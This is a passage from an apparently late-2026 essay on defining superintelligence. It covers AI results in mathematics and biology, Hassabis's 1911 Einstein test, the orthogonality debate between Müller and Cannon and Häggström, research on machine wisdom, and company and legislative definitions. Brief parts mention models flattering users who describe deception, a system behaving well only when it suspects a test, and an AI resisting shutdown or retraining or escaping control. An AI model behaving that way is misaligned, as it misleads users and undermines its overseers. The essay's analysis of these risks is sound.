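It is less clear whether this also transformed anything. Hundreds or even thousands of published results depended on the hypothesis, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the community's initial shock. But the paper also shows that an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990 can support the usual kind of hardness argument, with weaker conclusions. Complexity theorists lost a belief they had long relied on, but they can go on reasoning in much the same way.

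The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the fastest version in OpenAI's paper tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Mathematicians still value the result because they wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true.

Simpler proofs appeared within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and approaches. Knowing that a proof exists makes it far easier to find another, but the speed of these follow-ups suggests that humans could have proved the result themselves.

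An earlier result may involve more conceptual novelty. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by Nature. He said that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force, but that it had drawn together ideas already in the mathematical literature and had not made an Einstein-like leap from apparently unrelated material.

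AI can surprise experts. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* grids of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, and in October OpenAI lowered the best known value of ω to 2.25. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch recalled expecting either a further improvement or no news for about a month, which by then was a long silence. It never occurred to him that anyone would prove 2.25 to be the best possible, as OpenAI did in November for algorithms built from arithmetic operations. The same week, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. Because two companies' systems reached the same results at about the same time, it seems that existing ideas had brought those results close, as is often true when people make simultaneous discoveries.

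### An enzyme with several possible discoverers

Outside mathematics, even establishing whose idea something was can be hard. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

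If Anthropic is right and the agents worked alone, the finding was new to them, and they showed what Boden calls psychological creativity, even if the Copenhagen team made the finding first. If people steered the search, the creativity was partly theirs. If the Copenhagen work had somehow reached the model, the finding was not new in either of Boden's two senses. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do, so their value was uncertain too.

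### Could a machine of 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that would remove most of this uncertainty. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested training an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Examiners could then test for one of the greatest acts of human creativity using a theory that they already know but that would be new to the system.

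Hassabis said that a system that passed would be an AGI. Nearly every human would fail, including nearly every physicist alive in 1911, so his claim makes sense only if an AGI must have the abilities of the most exceptional people as well as typical ones. The test is too weak for superintelligence, because a system that passed would have matched one of the best human brains once, in one field, while Bostrom required a superintelligence to be much better than all of them.

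The cutoff date also makes the test considerably easier. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he realised that a person falling freely would not feel their own weight, which became the basis of general relativity. In 1911 he predicted that gravity bends light, though by only half the correct amount. Mathematicians had already worked out the necessary geometry. The system would still have to realise that gravity is the curvature of space and time, which took Einstein several more years and a mathematician's help, but a cutoff of 1904 would be a much harder test of transformation.

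*The Einstein Test* sets out a stricter procedure. Developers first submit their system's design and training method. An expert committee then chooses a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one, and supplies all the knowledge that came before it and nothing that came after. Otherwise, a developer who knew that the answer was general relativity could tailor the system to it. Even telling the system to work on gravity is a hint, since Einstein had to decide for himself that gravity was the problem. The number of attempts also matters, because if a million copies each propose a theory and a modern physicist picks out the right one, the physicist has done part of the work of discovery.

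Researchers have begun training models on old text. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used 54 billion tokens, under half a percent of the 15 trillion that Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge does not reliably remove it, so developers can't avoid the shortage of old text that way.

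The early results are poor. Science and Technology Daily describes a model called Machina Mirabilis, which an independent researcher trained on text from before 1900. He gave it physical evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of photons, but it mostly failed, even when given Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. Another team's model, supposedly limited to text up to 1930, sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, presumably because some of its documents had the wrong dates.

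A small model's failure may only mean that it had too little to learn from, so these results are weak evidence about frontier models. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Hassabis's company, argues that there is a deeper obstacle. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction, which Peirce illustrated with beans. If all the beans in a bag are white and a handful came from that bag, we can deduce that the handful is white. If every handful so far has been white, we may infer by induction that all the beans in the bag are white. If we find white beans on the table next to the bag, we may guess by abduction that they came from it.

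Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, so a model given Einstein's starting assumptions could plausibly work out the rest of his theory. But Zahavy argues that a language model is "structurally incapable" of arriving at those assumptions, because Einstein had too little data to generalise from and had to imagine how the world might be. Zahavy thinks a machine would need a realistic internal model of the physical world to imagine this way.

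An experiment by Mullainathan and colleagues supports part of this. They trained an AI model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, but the model came up with different wrong laws of gravity for different systems. The mathematical discoveries are evidence on the other side. Checking a proof is deduction, but finding one often requires a guess about which new object to define, and nothing in a list of rules about switches implies that a clique sum will help. A mathematician or a model can test such a guess almost immediately, whereas physicists had to wait until 1919 for an eclipse that let them measure how much the sun bends starlight. So AI may well be worse at this kind of leap in physics, but the evidence doesn't show that it is "structurally incapable" of making one.

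### Whether it matters who creates

Some people would deny that a machine was creative even if it passed Hassabis's test. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", since it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. That objection is hard to maintain for the Claude model's algorithm, because nobody at Anthropic knew how to order a computer to find it.

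The philosopher Berys Gaut argues more carefully that only agents can be creative. He holds that being creative requires a purpose, some understanding, and the ability to judge what one is making, which excludes lucky accidents and purely mechanical searches. Others would add conscious experience, which Bostrom's definition does not require.

The opposite view, that only the product counts, is too generous if taken literally. Ashby's doodling child eventually writes a correct equation, and a program that printed every possible string of symbols would eventually print Einstein's 1915 papers. Neither is creative, because neither can tell a good result from a bad one. A better test is how reliably a system produces good new ideas and picks them out. This covers most of what Gaut requires without assuming that the system has any experiences. For example, a model that finds one working proof among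 thousands of failed attempts has, in some sense, evaluated its own work.

Purposes and beliefs might still matter because they lead to better ideas. The writer Ian Leslie, discussing Zahavy's argument, suggests that great scientists often have deep convictions that guide their search when the data can't. Kepler had a mystical belief in the central place of the sun. Faraday, a devout Christian, expected apparently separate forces to be connected because one God had made them all. A machine with no convictions might look in the wrong places. But Faraday's belief would have been just as useful if it were false, because it helped by leading him to prefer theories that unify things. Engineers could try to give a machine the same preference, and Mullainathan has proposed judging AI systems by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as by how well they predict.

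Who created a work matters more in the arts than in science. Part of the value of a poem about losing a child may be that the poet lost one. If so, a program that produced the same words would not have written something of the same value. A proof is equally valid whoever finds it. The only kind of creativity Bostrom named was "scientific creativity", which depends least on the creator, but he also wanted superiority in "practically every field", including fields like poetry. Scientists could therefore all agree that a machine had surpassed human creativity in science while critics still disagreed about whether its poems counted.

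## What counts as surpassing human wisdom

Bostrom's early definition required a superintelligence to surpass the best human brains in scientific creativity, "general wisdom" and social skills. Most later definitions mention neither wisdom nor social skills. Wisdom dropped out gradually as writers came to use "intelligence" to mean skill at reaching goals, whatever they are.

### How wisdom left the definition

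In his 1998 mailing-list answer, Bostrom put general wisdom first among the three abilities he named. Eleven years later, he still counted wisdom and "social intuition" as parts of intelligence.

By 2012 Bostrom was using "intelligence" more narrowly. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it roughly as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out how to get what one wants, not deciding what is worth wanting. Bostrom used this definition to state the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

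Bostrom made the change because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can have a huge effect on the world whether or not philosophers would call it rational. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Few people would call the man wise, but Bostrom answered that he could still be a superb planner, and therefore very intelligent.

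*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an online essay, finds both meanings of intelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book. On page 22, where the book defines superintelligence, intelligence covers most or all human cognitive tasks, so wisdom presumably still counts as one of the "domains of interest". On page 107, where the book states the orthogonality thesis, intelligence again means prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning, which excludes wisdom.

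Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares removed wisdom from the definition more thoroughly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they define an intelligence as anything that does both prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is bringing about a chosen outcome.

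They separate prediction from the pursuit of goals because only prediction has an objective score. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue. Under the logarithmic rule behind perplexity, the forecaster expects to lose 0.72 bits by stating 80% and 1.34 bits by exaggerating to 99%, so stating the actual belief gives the better expected score. No similar rule can score the choice of goal. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled, though each is trying to bring about what the other wants to prevent.

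This definition covers part of wisdom. Knowing how far to trust one's own opinion is a large part of being wise, and the logarithmic rule rewards it. Foreseeing that a plan will make everyone miserable in ten years also counts, as prediction. But the definition does not require a mind to care about the misery. For Yudkowsky and Soares, goodness is one of many goals a mind could steer toward, and choosing it does not make the mind any better at steering.

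Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review of the book, objects that the definition merges understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good prediction requires steering, since a physicist has to plan experiments and may need to find stronger magnets. That seems right about physics, but much of what people admire in a wise adviser is judgement that somebody else acts on, and a definition based on steering fits such a person poorly.

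### Müller and Cannon's argument

Two philosophers think the double meaning has broken the best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set the argument out like this:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
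3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In Premise 1 it means general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities raised to a higher level. In Premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, just as "feathers are light" and "nothing light is dark" don't show that no feathers are dark, because "light" refers first to weight and then to color.

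Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If it means general intelligence, they think premise 2 looks false. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so a machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, premise 1 looks doubtful. A Go program is already superhuman at reaching its goal and threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think this couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

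They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. This comparison does not help their argument much, because the general gives up only an intermediate goal. She still wants to win the war, and an instrumental intelligence would make the same choice.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agreed that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal. But comparing two goals requires a standard, and the machine's standard is the goal it already has. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would evaluate a switch to protecting ecosystems by how many paperclips would result, so it would nearly always keep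 its original goal.

He did describe an exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip machine, and every paperclip it can find, unless the machine changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. In return, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine agrees for the sake of the paperclips. So even a machine that gives up a silly goal for a good one has not necessarily become wiser.

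Häggström answered Müller and Cannon's claim about the thoughts a Go machine ought to have by pointing out that intelligence also keeps an agent from believing false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the machine uses "bad" to mean "leading to fewer wins at Go", then it is false that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. He admitted that this reply fails if "bad" has a meaning that does not depend on anyone's goals. For intelligence to make a machine moral, he wrote, objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and discovering them would have to make the agent obey them. He was sceptical of this combination and called it the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Others find it easier to believe. The online essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that a mind millions of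 times smarter than John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and puts the chance that the thesis is true at about 50%.

Bostrom had tried to cover this case in 2012. He wrote that even if a fully rational agent would understand and follow moral facts, a machine could plan perfectly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them. This argument works for intelligence in the narrow sense, but less well for superintelligence as his 2014 book defines it, because a machine that far exceeds people in virtually all domains should have any faculty that people have.

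Müller and Cannon are therefore right about the word "superintelligence". Anyone who defines it broadly and then reasons with the narrow meaning should explain why they dropped the rest of the definition. They are less successful against the argument for risk, because one can restate premise 1 without mentioning intelligence, as the claim that machines may become much better than people at achieving their goals in nearly every real situation. Such a machine would have to understand ethics, if only to predict how people will behave, but it could understand ethics without acting on it. Müller and Cannon consider this possibility and answer that it would need a separate argument. Human behaviour provides part of that argument, since, as a commenter under *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* noted, people with a deep grasp of literature and a talent for moral philosophy have still wanted terrible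 things.

All of this concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for moving from the claim that a brilliant machine with bad goals could exist to the suggestion that one probably will. The possibility is enough to matter for a definition, which has to settle whether such a machine would count as superintelligent.

### What psychologists mean by wisdom

Putting wisdom back into the definition requires saying what it is. Psychologists have proposed at least half a dozen theories. In 2019 Igor Grossmann and other wisdom researchers surveyed their field, met in Toronto and settled on a "common wisdom model". *A Common Model Is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020) describes its two components. Perspectival metacognition is managing one's thinking by considering the context, taking several points of view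 and recognising the limits of what one knows. Moral aspirations include balancing one's own interests against other people's, pursuing the truth and aiming at the common good.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because he knows the patient's history better. She has to notice that she doesn't know enough, work out who does, check that his knowledge applies to this patient, and defer to him. None of this requires her to know more cardiology. She also shows moral aspirations by caring more about the patient than about her standing.

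Other researchers think the model leaves things out. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, want it to include the ability to work out what other people think and feel, which would bring back much of what Bostrom called social skills. Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, objects that it describes wise reasoning but not wise behaviour. She writes that after more than twenty years of studying wisdom, she can answer someone's life problem in a way that would probably score as wise, yet she still sometimes yells and slams doors. She thinks the missing part is emotional. In an earlier survey, 30 experts rated the importance of 47 characteristics to wisdom from 1 to 9. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge scored highest, at 8.8, but empathy and emotional regulation also scored high, at 8.3 and 8.0.

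Emotional regulation may be needed only to correct a human weakness, such as a bad temper, that a machine need not share. Empathy is harder to dismiss as a requirement for wisdom. Glück describes supporting a man who has just found out that his wife is cheating on him, and it is at least unclear whether someone could do that well by prediction alone.

### Proposals for wise machines

Johnson and colleagues think today's AI is clever but not wise, and that metacognition is the main thing it lacks. In their account, people need wisdom for problems that calculation cannot solve. The values at stake may have no common scale, nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes, or the decision may change what the person wants. People handle these problems with rules of thumb and stories about how things usually go, but the rules conflict. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust the experts" are both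 good advice, and people use metacognition to choose between them.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers could first train a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then train it to act humbly. Developers could also make it pause and look for outside confirmation whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, or add a separate module solely to criticise the main one's reasoning. Johnson and colleagues report no experiment in which a machine built this way gave better advice than a person. Since their paper appeared, models have become better at checking their own work.

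Johnson and colleagues would rather give machines wise ways of reasoning than the "right" values, partly because people disagree about values and partly because today's values may be mistaken. They also hope that good metacognition would lead machines to good aims, as it seems to in people. There is some evidence for this link in people. *Wisdom to give*, a study covering several cultures, found that people who scored higher on perspectival metacognition donated more real money and were more likely to vote and volunteer. The association was as large as that of all the study's socioeconomic markers combined.

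Such studies are weak evidence about machines because nearly all participants already care somewhat about other people, and thinking carefully about others' perspectives helps them act on that concern. A machine without that concern could consider the same perspectives and use them to drive a harder bargain.

### Which parts a program could pass

Testers could check some parts of the common wisdom model fairly easily, and others hardly at all.

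| Part of wisdom | A possible test | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing one's limits | See whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time | A system may judge itself well on quiz questions and badly on its own plans |
| Taking other perspectives | Ask it what each side in a dispute believes, then ask the people | Few, if the people are honest |
| Sensitivity to context | Change one detail that matters and one that doesn't, and see which changes the advice | Someone has to decide which details matter |
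| Long-term effects | Compare its forecasts with what happens | Results may take decades |
| Balancing interests | Have people rate its solutions | Raters may prefer solutions that favour them |
| Aiming at the common good | Watch what it does when this costs it something | It may behave well only because it suspects a test |

The metacognitive half of wisdom is mostly testable, and a machine could plausibly be superhuman at it. Calibration has a clear upper limit that few people come near. The moral half is harder to test because a system can answer questions about good aims correctly without having those aims.

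Johnson and colleagues suggest adapting the tasks psychologists give to people. Participants read about a social dilemma, such as siblings fighting over money, and say what should happen next. Trained raters then score the reasoning. Glück's confession about the slammed doors points to a weakness in this method. If she can produce a wise-sounding answer because she knows the literature, so can a language model trained on it.

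Judging wisdom above the human range is harder still. Glück remarks that recognizing a wise solution to a complex problem seems to take a lot of wisdom. Johnson and colleagues list as open questions whether AI wisdom might exceed human wisdom and how people would know. Mathematicians can check a proof they could not have found, but a person who needs very wise advice may reject it because they lack the wisdom to recognize it.

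### Experiments with models and people

Most experiments so far compare models with people on moral advice or social understanding, and the models often do better. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. In a typical question, the test-taker reads about a situation at work and picks the most effective of several responses. The models averaged 81% and people 56%. But the test designers supply the options and decide which one is right, whereas in life the hard part is often thinking of the option.

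In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 and other models with 1,907 people on tests of theory of mind. GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding hints, false beliefs and misdirection, but did worse on faux pas, stories in which someone says something hurtful without knowing it. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could identify what the speaker probably didn't know, but didn't state it as a definite conclusion. Another model, LLaMA2, beat people on the same stories, apparently because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story said. Scores alone would therefore have wrongly ranked LLaMA2 above GPT-4 on faux pas.

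Moral advice has no answer key, so researchers ask people to rate it. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) took dilemmas from The Ethicist, the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4o answer them too. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. This test comes closest to Bostrom's standard, since Appiah is a far better comparison than the average person. But the ratings measure how wise the advice sounds to strangers who will never have to follow it.

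We have good reason to distrust such ratings. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who talked to a flattering model about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace, and they rated the flattering answers as better. Under the common wisdom model, such flattery is close to the opposite of wise advice, yet a contest judged by ratings would reward it.

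Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested consistency, which does not depend on anyone's taste. They gave models and people moral dilemmas worded in two ways, so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both, and so reversed their advice when only the wording changed. People did not show this bias. It probably came from the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and developers could presumably correct it.

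By late 2026 newer models had replaced all of these and would probably score higher. That would not fix the gaps in the experiments, none of which followed people for long enough to see whether the advice was any good. A better experiment would randomly assign people to get help from a model or an experienced counsellor, then ask them and their families two years later how things had turned out.

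These models also didn't have to reason wisely about their own situations. Grossmann and the psychologist Ethan Kross found that people reason less wisely when they imagine a partner cheating on them than when they imagine it happening to someone else. A program that advises strangers has only faced the easier task of reasoning about other people's problems. For a machine, the harder task might be deciding whether to let its developers retrain it.

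### A superintelligence that wants titanium cubes

*Orthogonality*, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplements, argues that a machine could outplan every human being and use this ability only to make as many tiny, useless titanium cubes as it can. A competent person who badly needed money could work out how to make cubes efficiently, and boredom would not stop them. Another mind could do the same calculations and act on them directly, with no further reason for making cubes. It could "ace a written exam on ethics", but it would choose its actions by how many cubes they would produce.

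| Definition | Is the cube-maker superintelligent? |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Yes, if it can outdo people at every intellectual activity, moral philosophy included |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Yes if "general wisdom" means giving wise answers, no if it means having wise aims |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes, unless choosing worthwhile goals is a "domain of interest" |
| Legg–Hutter measure | Only if it also pursues the other rewards that its environments offer |
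| Genewein and colleagues | Yes, if somebody can get it to do the tasks |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Yes |
| Müller and Cannon, general intelligence | Probably not, because it would reconsider the cubes |

Pearce would also refuse, because he requires a superintelligence to tell important problems from trivial ones.

Two of the verdicts depend on whether the machine cooperates. It would counsel bereaved people superbly in exchange for titanium but might not try otherwise, so a tester who gave it no reason to try would record a failure. A chess grandmaster who refuses to play still has the ability, and a definition about ability should likewise count what the machine could do if it had a reason to.

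Bostrom's 1998 wording is the hardest to apply. In the mailing-list version, a superintelligence "greatly outperforms" people at general wisdom. That suggests judging it by its answers and advice, and the cube-maker could give good ones. Yet few people would call someone wise who gave excellent advice but spent their own life on something pointless. "Wisdom" covers both knowing how to live and living that way. In people the two overlap enough that we use one word for both, but a machine could have the knowledge without living by it at all.

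It therefore seems better to call the cube-maker a superintelligence and to say separately that it is not wise. Otherwise the word would not cover the kind of system that worries people most. The drawback is that calling a system "superintelligent" then tells readers nothing about whether its aims are good, although many people hear the word as praise.

### Would an enhanced person stay wise?

An enhanced human seems to avoid the problem, because a person already has human aims and nobody has to define wisdom in order to install it. Bostrom made a cautious version of this argument about uploads, writing that a digital copy of a person might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent. The argument should apply more strongly to someone who keeps their own brain. They would also keep their memories, their friends and the emotional capacities that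 Glück thinks the common model neglects.

Bostrom wrote that uploading or later enhancement could easily corrupt a person's values, and subtler changes could too. Glück and a colleague distinguished two ways people look back on painful experiences. Some look for a happy ending, which is associated with well-being. Others ask what happened and how they contributed to it, which is painful but associated with wisdom. A person who could adjust their own moods might well switch off the discomfort that prompts this kind of reflection.

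Greater intelligence would not fill the gap by itself. *Intelligence and Moral Development*, a research review, notes that practical wisdom takes more than a grasp of the rules. A person also has to notice what matters in a situation, think of different ways to respond, and carry out the best one. A fifteen-year-old produced by many rounds of embryo selection might out-argue every professor of ethics without ever having looked after anyone. Running an upload a thousand times faster would give it years of extra thought, but not the experience of being married, falling ill or apologizing to someone. Even ordinary experience does not guarantee wisdom. Neither experts nor the public think that everyone grows wiser with age, and Glück expects only a small minority to reach their peak in early old age.

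In his reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström argued that people are open to changing their goals partly because they are confused about what their goals are. This suggests that someone whose enhancement let them see their motives clearly might become as fixed in their goals as the paperclip machine. Whether that would be a loss depends on what those motives were. People might become more reliable if they discovered that they cared most about their children and about being honest, but someone who discovered that they cared most about winning might stop pretending otherwise.

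Enhanced people might also lose the constant correction of mistakes and excuses that keeps others sensible. Someone far cleverer than everyone around them would hear fewer objections worth listening to, and could find a good answer to nearly all of them. Several enhanced people who knew each other well would be safer in this respect than one alone.

On balance, an enhanced person is more likely than a machine built from scratch to have recognisably human aims, at least while the changes are small. But having human aims would not satisfy the 1998 definition, which requires much more wisdom than the wisest people have. Someone who became a thousand times better at planning but no wiser would not meet it, and would have far more power to act on their mistakes.

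## Definitions written by companies, campaigners and lawmakers

Companies, campaigners and lawmakers need more precise definitions than philosophers, who can use a phrase like "general wisdom" because no money or legal penalty depends on its meaning. A company that promises investors superintelligence may one day have to show that it has built it, and a developer facing a ban needs to know which systems the ban covers. The definitions these groups have written mostly leave out wisdom, and some depend less on how intelligent a system is than on who controls it or how much harm it could do.

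### What the companies promise

The definition of AGI was the first to have money depend on it. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under its contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, OpenAI could withhold technology it developed after reaching AGI, so the two companies needed a more precise definition. In December 2024 The Information reported that they had agreed OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could earn about $100 billion in profits. Profit is much easier to check than intelligence, but it is a poor substitute. A narrow program that placed advertisements very well might earn that much, while a brilliant system whose work was given away would earn nothing. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

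In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI might exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Under the definition in an OpenAI policy paper from April 2026, a system must outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. This is close to the "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues rejected. By November the company was citing perplexity instead.

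Meta described superintelligence in two ways on the same day in July 2025. In a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was in sight but did not define it. He described an assistant that knows its users well and helps them reach their goals, perhaps through glasses that see what they see. "Personal" refers to who uses the system, not how capable it is. On a call with investors, he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. An assistant could do most of what the letter promises, such as helping someone be a better friend, without coming near that standard.

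*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article, quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warning about the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". This is one of the few definitions that give a number for the margin over humans, but there is no unit of intelligence to multiply by a thousand.

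A new contract with OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. Nine days later, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that the company would build "humanist superintelligence". He described this as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people, has limited autonomy and tends to specialise in one field. His description drops the breadth requirement that excludes chess programs from Bostrom's definition. One of Suleyman's examples was a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a set of difficult published medical cases. Doctors averaged about 20%, but they had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines, so the comparison favoured the system. In Bostrom's terms, a system that far surpassed the best doctors would be a "medical superintelligence".

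"Humanist" also adds a condition about aims. A system that turned against its users would no longer be a humanist superintelligence, even though it would be just as capable. Yudkowsky and Soares's maker of titanium cubes could never be one because of its aims.

Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Sutskever founded with two colleagues in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, does not define superintelligence. On its website, the company describes a safe superintelligence as its one goal and one product. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in 2025, before it had sold anything. In an interview that November, Sutskever compared the system he had in mind to a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, an eager student who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. This standard is based on the ability to learn, like Chollet's or that of Goldfeder and colleagues. If the company used it, it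 could claim success before its system had mastered any profession.

All of these companies had commercial reasons to call their goal superintelligence, and in 2025 doing so had little downside for them. The downside could become large if a government banned superintelligence.

### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill posted by Senator Bernie Sanders's office, would stop the construction of AI data centres. It quotes the statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition, which are "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

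The statement's preamble defines superintelligence as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is about as strict as Bostrom's 1998 wording. A system must outperform all humans, not just typical ones, but the definition doesn't specify whether it must beat them individually or working together. "Essentially all" lets a system fall short on a few tasks. Creativity and wisdom count only if they are cognitive tasks. No frontier model of late 2026 would meet this definition.

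A strict definition made sense for a petition, because people could sign it without opposing the AI tools that the preamble praises as possible ways to improve health and prosperity. The same definition would work less well in a law against development, because nobody can test whether a system is superior to all humans until somebody has built it. A company could train a series of increasingly capable models and honestly maintain that none had met the definition.

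Campaigners in Britain tried to deal with this by covering earlier stages too. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI and monitor and restrict its "precursors". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a version in Parliament as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and that such private members' bills very rarely become law. By September 2026 there was a bill in each country, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked them to a growing fear that powerful systems would escape human control.

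### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve it.

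The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on any AI system that meets either of two tests. The first is about performance and covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second is about danger and covers a system able "to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

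Nearly every phrase in the performance test makes it easier to meet than the definitions philosophers use.

"Can easily be modified" covers systems that do not yet have the ability. A developer might add it with a little extra training, better tools or more processing time, or uncover it by removing safeguards. Without this phrase, a company could keep a model just below the line and let customers make the final changes. But the summary doesn't specify who must find the modification easy, and a change that is easy for a company with a large data centre may be impossible for a hobbyist.

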